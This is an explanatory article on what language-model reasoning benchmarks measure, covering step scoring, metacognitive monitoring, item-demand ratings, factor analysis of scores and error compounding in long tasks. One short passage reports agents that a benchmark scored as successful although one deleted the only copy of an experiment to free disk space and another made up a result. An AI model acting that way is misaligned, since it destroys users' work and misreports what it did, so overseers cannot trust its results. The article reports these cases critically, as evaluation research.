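# What reasoning benchmarks for language models measure: solving problems in sequence, detecting errors and self-monitoring

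## What a reasoning benchmark records, and which capacities are in question

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems, with a rule for scoring responses, that researchers use to compare how well language models reason. Language models are computer programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce new text. They answer questions, write software and work through mathematics, and the people who build, buy or regulate them want to know how far to trust the results. Most reasoning benchmarks count correct final answers, but reliability also depends on whether a model performs consistently and whether anyone can foresee or notice its failures. Other capacities therefore matter too, such as finding an error, repairing it, recognising a doubtful answer and abandoning a method that isn't working.

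A benchmark item is a problem together with whatever the scorer needs to mark it. The scoring rule turns each response into a number, and the benchmark's headline figure is usually the average. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric (its word for the scoring rule) that together stand in for a phenomenon, the ability the benchmark's makers want to measure. Its worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, which marks a response correct if its answer is identical to the one on file. This is final-answer scoring, which ignores the steps that led to the answer.

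Nobody can observe "mathematical reasoning" directly. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capacity its makers say it measures. A test's validity therefore depends on the claim being made. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they ask for more clarity when people use the results as evidence of logical reasoning. Such broader claims are common, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) states that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities.

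Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the capacity being tested, such as a formatting quirk, a mistake in the answer key, or test questions that leaked into a model's training text. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, call this construct-irrelevant variance. In *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that it can't be detected from an aggregate score, which they compare to an exam average reported without the results for each question.

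Models often produce a reasoning trace, the text they write while working towards a final answer. The transcript of a person thinking aloud is also a reasoning trace, and Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds to compare them in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. Final-answer scoring ignores the trace. Other scoring rules use it, and they can give quite different scores to the same piece of work.

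### One problem, five scores

Take this item. A school buys 6 boxes of pencils with 24 pencils in each box, and hands out 15 pencils to each of its 8 classes. How many pencils are left? The answer on file is 24. Suppose that a model writes:

Step 1: 6 × 24 = 144 pencils bought.
Step 2: 8 × 15 = 130 pencils handed out.
Step 3: 144 − 130 = 14 pencils left.

The error is in step 2, where 8 × 15 should be 120. The model gives 14 as its final answer. It reports 90% confidence when the experimenter asks, and does not withdraw the answer when given the option.

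| Score | What the scorer compares | Result | Capacity in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 14 with the answer on file | Wrong | Arriving at the right result |
| Correctness of each step | Each line with correct working | 2 of 3, or 1 of 3 | Carrying out the steps |
| Location of the first error | The line that a reader picks out with "step 2" | Depends on the reader | Error detection |
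| Stated confidence | 90% with the outcome | Squared error of 0.81 (0 is best) | Metacognitive monitoring |
| Answer or abstain | The decision to keep the answer with the outcome | Kept a wrong answer | Metacognitive control |

The step score has two possible values because step 3 subtracts correctly from 144 but subtracts the wrong number. A scorer who checks each calculation in isolation will mark the step correct, while one who requires every line to be true of the pencils will mark it wrong. Under either rule, the step score can differ from the final-answer score. If step 3 instead read "144 − 130 = 24", the two mistakes would cancel, and final-answer scoring would give full marks to a solution with only one correct calculation out of three.

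Locating the first error is a different task from solving the problem, because the reader is given a trace to examine. The reader may be another model, a person, or the same model in a fresh session. Scorers ask for the first error because later lines carry it forward. Being able to solve the problem helps but isn't enough. A reader who works out that 24 pencils remain knows that 14 is wrong, but still has to find which step introduced the error. A reader could also check 8 × 15 and name step 2 without ever finishing the problem.

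One simple rule for scoring stated confidence squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that states 90% confidence in a wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.9², or 0.81. If it had stated 20% confidence in the same wrong answer, the penalty would have been 0.04. A single item shows little about confidence, so researchers check over many items whether stated confidence matches the share of right answers (calibration) and whether it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones (discrimination).

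Scoring a model's choice to answer or abstain requires a payoff. In most of the tasks in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), the model answers first, then chooses whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet that it is right. In another task, the model chooses before answering. It can answer directly for full credit if right and none if wrong, ask for a hint and try for half credit, or decline and receive a quarter of the credit.

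In the second arrangement, ignoring the hint, a model with probability p of being right scores p on average by answering directly and 0.25 by declining, so declining is better only when p is below 0.25. A model that estimates its chance of solving the pencil problem at 90% is right to answer given that estimate, but the estimate is wrong. A model that estimated its chance at 10% and answered anyway would have a sound estimate but make a poor decision. Here too, one item is little evidence, because a model that withdraws every answer would have withdrawn this one as well.

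### Object level and meta level

Psychologists had terms for these differences long before anyone tested language models. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) studied how people manage their own memories, using a student preparing for an exam as their recurring example. They divided cognition into an object level, which carries out the task, and a meta level, which holds a working model of the object level. The object level has no model of the meta level.

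Two flows of information, monitoring and control, connect the levels. Monitoring passes information about the work up to the meta level. Through control, the meta level starts work below, lets it continue or stops it. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control gives the meta level no information, so a system needs monitoring as a separate component to control itself sensibly. Monitoring can also exist without control, in a mechanism they call "spylike", which observes the work but cannot affect it.

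Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, extended the scheme from memory to reasoning and problem solving. They compare it to a thermostat, which registers the temperature and switches the furnace on or off. Someone confident in an answer acts on it. Someone unsure hesitates, looks for more information or tries another approach, and someone who feels the problem is beyond them may ask for help or give up. A thermostat responds to the temperature itself, but a person's sense of certainty rests on cues, such as how quickly the answer came to mind, that may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

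For language models, metacognitive monitoring means assessing one's own knowledge, progress or likelihood of being right. Metacognitive control means using that assessment to decide whether to continue, check, change method, abstain or ask. In the pencil example, the three lines of arithmetic belong to the object level, the 90% figure comes from monitoring, and the decision to keep the answer is an act of control. Cacioli makes the same distinction between what a model knows and whether it knows what it knows. These terms don't imply that a model feels certain or doubtful, since the scores concern its output.

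Finding an error in someone else's solution is harder to classify, partly because researchers use the word "metacognition" loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that the word often refers to simply reflecting on outputs and revising them, with only a loose connection to the psychology. One of their examples is a "meta-reasoning" test in which models judge whether a solution is correct, identify faulty steps and explain what is wrong. By Nelson and Narens's definition, a model that checks someone else's solution is doing object-level work, even though the material is reasoning. It works at the meta level when it assesses its own checking or its own solution.

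Nelson and Narens also treated people's reports about their own minds as data to be explained, much as a student of optics examines a telescope to learn where it distorts instead of trusting the view through it. The same caution suits a model's stated confidence and its reasoning trace. Both are outputs, and research has to establish how closely they correspond to the process that produced the answer.

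### Checking a step, judging an approach, repairing a mistake

Li and colleagues, whose taxonomy divides reasoning into 28 elements, distinguish two kinds of checking. Verification is checking whether a particular step or conclusion is correct. Evaluation is judging whether the reasoning as a whole is on track, and whether to persist or change course. In their example, a child building a LEGO spaceship verifies by testing whether two pieces connect, and evaluates by considering whether the build is turning into a spaceship.

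The pencil problem can show the difference. Suppose that a model divides the 144 pencils by 8 to get 18 for each class, subtracts the 15 that each class received, and reports that 3 pencils are left. Every calculation is right, but 3 is what remains of one class's equal share, and the question was about the whole school, which has 8 × 3 = 24 pencils left. Checking the arithmetic line by line would reveal no error. A model that evaluated its reasoning might have caught the problem at the division, by asking whether this method leads to the required quantity. Verifying the final conclusion against the question would also catch it, but only at the end. That delay doesn't matter on a three-line problem, but on a long one, a solver can put most of its effort into a hopeless method without taking a single incorrect step.

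Li and colleagues classify verification as an operation, like breaking a problem into parts, and evaluation of one's reasoning as one of the "meta-cognitive controls". Nelson and Narens use "control" more narrowly, for the decision to persist or switch, and count judging progress as monitoring. Sequential organization, the ordering of reasoning steps where their order matters, is separate from both verification and evaluation, because a solver can order its steps perfectly without checking any of them. The original solution to the pencil problem needs some sequential organization, since the subtraction has to follow both multiplications, although the multiplications can come in either order.

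Error detection and self-correction differ in a similar way. Error detection is finding a mistake in a solution, whoever wrote it. Self-correction is finding and repairing a mistake in one's own work, which requires much more. The solver usually isn't told that a mistake exists, so it has to suspect one, trace it to step 2, replace 130 with 120 and update the later steps, all while leaving step 1 unchanged. If step 2 is corrected but the final answer is still 14, the solution is still wrong.

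Research on people gives some reason to treat noticing an error and correcting it as separate capacities. Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, treats error monitoring and decisions based on confidence as two distinct basic processes. Ackerman and Thompson describe experiments in which people had a stronger feeling of having made an error after wrong answers than after right ones. Participants could not reconsider their answers, so it remained unclear whether that feeling prompts people to correct them.

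### What a task needs and what its score records

A solver may need one of these capacities to do well on a benchmark even though the benchmark's score is no measure of it. Let s be the share of problems on which a solver slips, d the share of those slips that it notices, and r the share of noticed slips that it repairs. If it never spoils correct work, then

final-answer score = (1 − s) + s × d × r.

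Two solvers can get the same benchmark score while relying on self-correction to different degrees. If one solver makes mistakes on 10 problems in 100 and never notices them, it scores 90%. If another makes mistakes on 40, notices 30 of them and corrects all 30, it also scores 90%, but a third of its marks come from self-correction. If responses were limited to a length that left no room for checking, the second solver would drop to 60% and the first would still score 90%. In practice, the calculation would also have to subtract right answers that a solver changes to wrong ones.

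The same holds for more ordinary abilities. The GSM8K paper acknowledges that its problems require reading comprehension as well as logical reasoning, and it supplies a calculator because arithmetic could confound the results. Bean and colleagues would go further and let a model answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring program then evaluates. A model could then submit 6 × 24 − 8 × 15 for the pencil problem and get full marks, and the slip in step 2 would never arise. This is an improvement if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can set up a problem, but it removes the useful part of the item if the aim is to measure whether the model notices its own mistakes.

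The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automating grading can favour constructs that a machine can readily score over the ones that evaluators care about. A program can easily compare 14 with 24. It is harder to score whether a solver was right to abandon a method halfway through, because somebody first has to decide what it should have done at that point, and most benchmarks don't include that answer.

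## What test items require and what scores have in common

Scores on a benchmark meant to measure reasoning may in practice depend on reading skill, specialist knowledge or lucky guesses. To find out what a benchmark measures, researchers can rate what each item requires of a solver. They can also compare scores across many models without examining the items, since two tests of the same ability should rank models in much the same order.

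### Rating the demands of an item

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. They call the rated collection ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. Each scale runs from 0, for an item that does not require the ability, to 5 or more. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge.

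The remaining two scales measure how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need to complete it, both of which can make the item harder without requiring more ability. Length matters because benchmark makers often raise difficulty by combining several easy tasks into one item. If a model gets 95% of simple additions right, and its errors are independent, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. The lower score could be mistaken for weaker arithmetic, even though no single addition is harder. In addition to the 18 scales, a separate measure called unguessability gives the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

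Three of the ability scales concern metacognition:

- *Identifying relevant information* rates how far a solver has to recognise what helps with the task and what doesn't.
- *Critical thinking processes* rates the need to monitor or regulate several lines of thought.
- *Calibrating knowns and unknowns* rates the need to recognise the limits of one's own knowledge.

Every scale has a written rubric that describes each level and gives three example items for it. One illustration in the paper is the Sally-Anne test, in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This item might get a 4 for modelling other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

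OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to the whole collection, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check them, five people rated a sample of items and then settled on a consensus. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between their consensus and GPT-4o, where 0.7 usually counts as good. This is decent evidence that people and GPT-4o read the rubrics the same way, but it doesn't establish that a model needs the abilities a reader thinks an item requires. Zhou and colleagues treat successful prediction as a further test of whether it does.

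### What the ratings reveal about benchmarks

The distribution of ratings within a benchmark is its demand profile. Zhou and colleagues check this profile for sensitivity and specificity. A benchmark is sensitive if its items cover many levels of the ability it targets, and specific if they require little else. Many well-known benchmarks lack at least one of these properties.

The Civil Service Examination questions in AGIEval are supposed to test logical reasoning, but they also require considerable competence on nearly every other scale. The reasoning part of LiveBench, meant to test logical and spatial reasoning, has a similar problem. Three tests of reasoning about time (TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA) cover too narrow a range of difficulty to measure improvement well. Across all the benchmarks, most items require no spatial reasoning or modelling of other minds.

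Differences in what the tests require also help explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which summarizes the version of the study later published in *Nature*, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test labelled "reasoning" and below 15% on another.

To score a model on a scale, Zhou and colleagues take the items on which no other demand is higher than the one the scale measures. They plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for natural science. It got 62% of the relevant items right, but that percentage depends on the mix of items. Adding 500 copies of the hardest ones would lower it to below 40% without changing the ability estimate.

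The method can lower a model's score for one ability because the model lacks another. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a follow-up analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives the example of an item rated level 4 for formal science and level 3 for natural science. A model that is strong in formal science but very weak in natural science will fail the item, and the failure will count against its formal science. In ADeLe, items that demand a lot of metacognition also tend to demand a lot of abstraction, so a failure of abstraction can lower a model's metacognition score.

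The scorer marks only the answer, so even the scale for calibrating knowns and unknowns measures success on items that seem to need monitoring. This is weaker evidence of monitoring than measuring it directly would be.

### Predicting success on new items

If the ratings capture what makes items hard for models, they should predict which items a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 models, training a simple statistical predictor for each one on the 18 ratings and the unguessability figure. They judged each predictor by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A model's average accuracy, the usual basis for expecting success or failure, also scores 0.5 because it gives every item the same chance.

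The predictor averaged 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had not seen in training, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the question's text matched it on familiar tasks but scored 0.69 on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore lost some predictive power on unfamiliar material, but less than the text-based model did. The loss was larger when predicting the success of models that write out long reasoning before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, the predictor's score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

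Microsoft's summary reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. The 2025 paper also gives 0.88 for GPT-4o, but as an AUROC on familiar tasks, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. A percentage of correct predictions would also need to be compared with a baseline. GPT-4o answered 71% of the ADeLe items correctly, so always predicting success on those items would be correct 71% of the time.

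The collection is becoming too easy for newer models. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* covers 21 models and finds that the best score is now above 5 on every scale, while no item is rated above 5. Estimates for the strongest models therefore depend on how often they fail questions well within their ability, which is useful for judging reliability but an unreliable way to estimate the upper limit of an ability. The items are also text-only, the models had no tools, and the data exclude Anthropic's Claude models.

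### Finding common factors in scores

The other approach needs no judgement about the items. Suppose five models take four benchmarks, two in mathematics and two in finding the error in a given piece of work. These scores are invented.

| Model | Word problems | Algebra | Errors in proofs | Errors in code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 24 | 36 | 32 | 30 |
| B | 47 | 49 | 31 | 33 | 40 |
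| C | 48 | 52 | 48 | 52 | 50 |
| D | 51 | 53 | 67 | 69 | 60 |
| E | 76 | 72 | 68 | 64 | 70 |

Two benchmarks correlate positively when the models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. Here the correlation is 0.98 both between the two maths tests and between the two error tests. Correlations between a maths test and an error test are lower but still strong, at 0.70 to 0.73.

Factor analysis accounts for such a pattern by supposing that a few unobserved quantities, called factors, lie behind all the scores. With one factor, and with each score measured from the benchmark's average,

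score = loading × factor + error.

Each model has one value for the factor, and each benchmark has one loading, which gives the strength of its connection to the factor. The error term covers whatever is specific to that benchmark, such as an unusual answer format. Each additional factor adds another loading and factor value to the equation. In the exploratory version, a computer finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations, without the researcher specifying in advance what the factors are. The researcher then names each factor based on which benchmarks load on it.

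Principal component analysis is similar but leaves out the error term. It finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. In this table, that combination is the plain average in the last column, which accounts for 85% of the variation. The contrast between maths and error-finding accounts for another 14%.

Even when one factor explains 85% of the variance in scores, models can differ in ways that matter. Models B and D average 48 and 52 on the maths tests, but 32 and 68 on the error tests. Someone who compared only their maths scores would think them about equal, and might pick the much worse one for checking other people's work.

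### How much one factor explains

Real benchmarks produce similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that, in a factor analysis of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance and every benchmark loaded heavily on it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks. In batteries of human intelligence tests, a single factor usually accounts for 40–60%.

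The share of variance that the first component explains may be falling. Krakauer also grouped models by release date and analysed each group on four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline.

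Other analyses keep several factors. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) keeps three because that result was stable and interpretable. The GSM8K word problems loaded most strongly on a factor labeled quantitative reasoning. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, loaded most strongly on one labeled misconception resistance. The scores were too uncertain to rank the leading models on these factors with confidence.

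In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns examined what the dominant factor might be. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of logic and language problems. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. (This isn't directly comparable with the figures above, which are shares of all the variance.) Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns suspected that it largely reflected model size.

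The thesis therefore proposes a "structured capabilities model" with two changes. It uses model size to help estimate abilities, and it assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, rather than a straight line, as ability rises. On this curve, a rise from 90% to 99% reflects a much larger gain in ability than one from 50% to 59%. With both changes, no single factor dominated any longer, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

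Kearns also ran the analysis with the curve and without size, and the shares were almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Most of the change therefore evidently came from the scale on which the scores were expressed, rather than from accounting for size. Removing the effect of size did lower the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for part of what they have in common. The new model also predicted scores on held-out tasks with a smaller average error than an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant. The thesis makes a good case against treating a dominant factor as an ability, but its case for the particular abilities it proposes instead is weaker.

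### Why correlated scores do not prove a single capacity

Krakauer distinguishes the statistical finding that intelligence test scores rise together from the causal claim that a single capacity makes them rise. The correlation alone can't support the causal claim. Among children, for example, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, though no single capacity produces them.

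Language models' scores on different tests can correlate for many other reasons. Newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, so a sample that spans several years will show strong correlations whatever the tests measure. Developers also train their models on overlapping collections of text and work to improve results on the same well-known benchmarks. An old argument from the psychology of intelligence applies too. If every test draws on many small abilities, any two tests will share some of them, and their scores will correlate even without a general ability.

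High correlations among all tests are a problem for benchmark makers. Bean and colleagues note that a valid test should correlate with tests of similar phenomena and only with those. Psychologists call these requirements convergent and discriminant validity. The invented error tests meet both fairly well, correlating at 0.98 with each other and about 0.7 with mathematics. If every correlation in the table were 0.98, there would be no statistical reason to treat error-finding as a separate ability.

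The results also depend on which models and benchmarks are included. Zhou and colleagues object that adding models to the sample can change the factors, whereas an ADeLe ability is calculated from one model's answers alone. The choice of benchmarks matters even more here, because factor analysis can find only differences that at least one benchmark measures. Without the two error columns in the invented table, one factor would explain 99% of the variance, and the large difference between models B and D would disappear. A dominant general factor among benchmarks that score final answers is therefore not evidence that models with high scores on that factor are also good at detecting errors or monitoring themselves.

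### Starting from a theory of cognition

Some researchers list capacities first and then build tests for them. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) took this approach at Google DeepMind in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, to compare AI systems with people across the whole range of human cognition. They list ten faculties, of which eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting habitual responses. Problem solving and social cognition combine several of the others.

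This definition of metacognition has three parts. Metacognitive knowledge is what a system knows about its own abilities, limitations and habits. Monitoring includes estimating the chance of being right, judging how well the system has learned something, noticing errors and recalling where information came from. Control is the system's use of that knowledge and monitoring to change what it does, for instance by correcting an error or choosing a different way to learn.

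For each faculty, Burnell and colleagues propose a suite of tasks that isolate it as far as possible and vary in format and difficulty. The tasks should be private, so that no system has seen them in training, and an independent third party should audit them. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. A system's score on a faculty would be the percentage of these people it outperforms.

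A human baseline makes a score easier to interpret. If a model notices 60% of its errors, it helps to know whether most people would notice 40% or 90%. A model that does better than most people may still be unreliable, since most people may be poor at the task. Burnell and colleagues also say that researchers have not yet shown how a weakness in any one faculty affects real work, and they consider it essential to test a system on the actual job before deploying it. Their paper contains no results, and the profiles it shows are of hypothetical systems.

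Hardly any suitable tests exist for some of the faculties. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), DeepMind's announcement accompanying the framework, lists learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the areas with the largest gaps. DeepMind invited the public to design tests for these five in a competition on the data-science platform Kaggle, with $200,000 in prizes. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and the organisers scheduled the results for 1 June.

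Cui, Jiang and colleagues presented a finished benchmark, CogProbe, in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026. It is based on ACT-R, a psychological theory that explains thinking as separate modules working together. From this theory they derived five capabilities: setting goals, retrieving knowledge, carrying out rules, making associations and analogies, and metacognitive monitoring. These divide into 16 operations, four of which belong to metacognitive monitoring: self-checking, "rationality evaluation", error correction and updating working memory.

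The metacognitive tests reuse the questions for 11 of the other operations. After the model answers, the experimenters ask how confident it is and whether its reasoning was sound, and the model may then revise its answer. Revision often lowered scores. On an English test of following rules, Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.40 with extended reasoning switched on and 0.13 after reflection, so it must have abandoned correct answers on at least 27% of the items. GPT-4.1's score on the same test rose from 0.17 to 0.25.

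Cui and colleagues take such losses as a sign that a model never really understood the task. They may be right, but the losses could also occur because the request to reflect implies that the first answer was wrong. They also describe the capabilities they test as "orthogonal", meaning independent of one another. Their evidence is that four experts largely agreed on which operation each item requires. Like GPT-4o's ratings for ADeLe, this agreement concerns what the items demand, not whether scores on the 16 operations vary independently across models. The strong correlations between ordinary benchmarks give reason to doubt that they do.

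### Where the schemes put error detection and monitoring

All three schemes have a place for metacognition, but they divide it differently.

| Capacity | Zhou and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing one's own error | No separate scale; closest to critical thinking processes | Metacognitive monitoring | Metacognitive monitoring (self-checking) |
| Judging whether an answer is right | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Metacognitive monitoring | Metacognitive monitoring (rationality evaluation) |
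| Repairing the error | No separate scale | Metacognitive control | Metacognitive monitoring (error correction) |
| Changing a failing approach | Part of critical thinking processes | Metacognitive control, or flexibility under executive functions | No separate operation |

Of these schemes, Burnell and colleagues' is the closest to Nelson and Narens's division between monitoring and control. Cui and colleagues count both noticing and repairing an error as monitoring, so a model could get a low monitoring score because it never notices its mistakes or because it notices them but repairs them badly. None of the schemes has a separate category for finding an error in someone else's solution, which would presumably count as reasoning or problem solving.

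The schemes would also treat the same performance differently. Suppose a model solves the pencil problem at the first attempt. In ADeLe, the right answer counts towards the model's ability on whichever scale has the highest rating for that item, which could be a metacognition scale. In CogProbe, the model would then have to reconsider its answer, and would do well by keeping it. The item could not test Burnell and colleagues' error monitoring, because the model made no error. A test of that ability needs problems that the model gets wrong, and these differ between models.

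## Solving problems in sequence

Solving a problem in sequence means reaching a result through several steps, at least some of which depend on earlier ones. Li and colleagues reviewed 1,598 papers on language-model reasoning and found that 46% examine sequential organization, while only 9% study working backwards from a goal. Solving problems in sequence takes several abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

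### The parts of a sequential problem

A tank holds some water. Someone drains half of it, then adds 20 litres, and the tank now holds 50 litres. How much did it hold at the start? A solver can subtract 20 from 50 to get 30, then double 30 to get 60. Even this short problem can involve five things:

- *Sequential organization*, the ordering of steps, matters here because doubling 50 and then subtracting 20 would give 80.
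- *Temporal order* is the order of events in the problem. The draining came before the refill, so the solver's steps run in the opposite direction to the events.
- *Forward chaining* is reasoning from known facts towards the goal, as this solution does by starting from the 50 litres. Backward chaining starts from the goal and asks what the solver would need to know to reach it.
- *Decomposition* is dividing a problem into parts and combining the results. The parts here are undoing the refill and undoing the draining.
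- *State tracking* is keeping an up-to-date record of something that changes. To check the answer, a solver can follow the water level from 60 to 30 to 50.

State tracking is harder for some kinds of change than for others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four levels, using variables in a computer program. A variable may keep its first value, take a new value that replaces the old one, change by an amount such as x + 5, or swap values with another variable. A reader needs only the latest value when new values replace old ones, but has to account for every earlier change when the updates are like x + 5. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the two easier levels, but their accuracy on the other two fell sharply as the sequences grew longer, to nearly zero on the hardest problems.

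Recalling facts from a long text is a separate ability from tracking state. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and Renda, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens (words and word fragments). Models with near-perfect recall differed widely in state tracking, which also deteriorated much more than recall as the input grew.

Writing down intermediate results helps with state tracking, but not always. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a row. In half the measurements, the model's limit was 50 items or fewer, and the highest was 627. In 77 models that can work with or without extended reasoning, the median change from switching it on was zero. Dai and Fan suggest that a written note helps only if the model can tell which point in the input the note refers to, which is difficult when every item looks the same.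 The intermediate results in a maths problem have names, such as "pencils bought", so a model can write them down and find them again.

### What benchmarks require and what the final answer hides

Different kinds of benchmark draw on these abilities to different degrees.

| Subject | Typical task | Where order matters | State to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Find a number from given facts | A step must follow the steps whose results it uses | A few quantities, usually written down |
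| Logic | Decide whether a conclusion follows from stated rules | Each inference needs its premises, but many orders work | The facts established so far |
| Planning | Find a series of moves that reaches a goal | Every move must be legal after the previous ones | The position of every piece |
| Coding | Repair a program or set up a server | The next command may depend on the last one's output | Files, versions and settings |

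Logic problems can often be solved by either forward or backward chaining, and large coding tasks usually need to be broken into smaller parts. Temporal order is central to tests such as TimeQA but irrelevant to most geometry problems.

Scoring only the final answer can reward faulty work in any of these subjects. In the pencil problem, two arithmetic mistakes could cancel out. Similar faults in practical work can do real damage. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents, models that pursue a goal by using tools over many steps. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent had freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment. In another, it had made up a result instead of computing it.

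When a benchmark gives credit only for complete solutions, a solver that goes wrong on the last move of a 127-move puzzle gets the same zero as one that goes wrong on the first. Some benchmarks avoid this by marking every step, and others give credit for partial progress. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives partial credit on 46 long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The best model, Grok 4.5, earned an average of 51% of the available credit but earned at least 95% of the credit on only 13 tasks.

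### How small error rates compound

Suppose that a solver has the same chance p of getting each step right, whatever happened before. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and a third step multiplies it by p again. The chance of completing n steps without an error is therefore

p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

| Chance of getting a step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to about 50% |
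|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column comes from solving the formula for length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) shows that success falls to a chosen level s after about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can therefore make progress falsely appear to be slowing.

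They also state the formula's two simplifying assumptions. The error rate stays constant, and the solver never corrects a mistake. Neither holds in general.

### When steps are not independent

To test whether the error rate stays constant, Sinha and colleagues separated planning (deciding what to do) from execution (doing it). They gave models a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Since the experimenters supplied both the plan and the knowledge, any failure had to be in execution.

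Five of the seven models in the main experiment were almost perfect on the first turn. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, still had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns correctly when it answered without written reasoning. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. In very large models, the effect of length mostly disappeared but self-conditioning remained. Qwen3 models with extended reasoning showed no self-conditioning.

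In a further test, models received all the words at once. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025. The test provides good evidence about looking things up and keeping a total, but little evidence about sequential organization, because numbers give the same total in any order.

Errors also cluster in practical work. In software tasks, Rahman and colleagues found that an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In general computer tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

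Clustering makes the average error rate misleading for estimating the chance of a flawless run. It does not reduce that chance, because nothing after the first error can affect it. At the rates for software tasks, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run, and putting the 95.2% average success rate into the formula gives a 25% chance of completing 28 steps without an error. The formula should use the 97.0% success rate after a correct step, which gives 43%.

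The same problem affects measurements of decline within a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. Part of that fall may come from runs that had already gone wrong rather than from the length of the runs.

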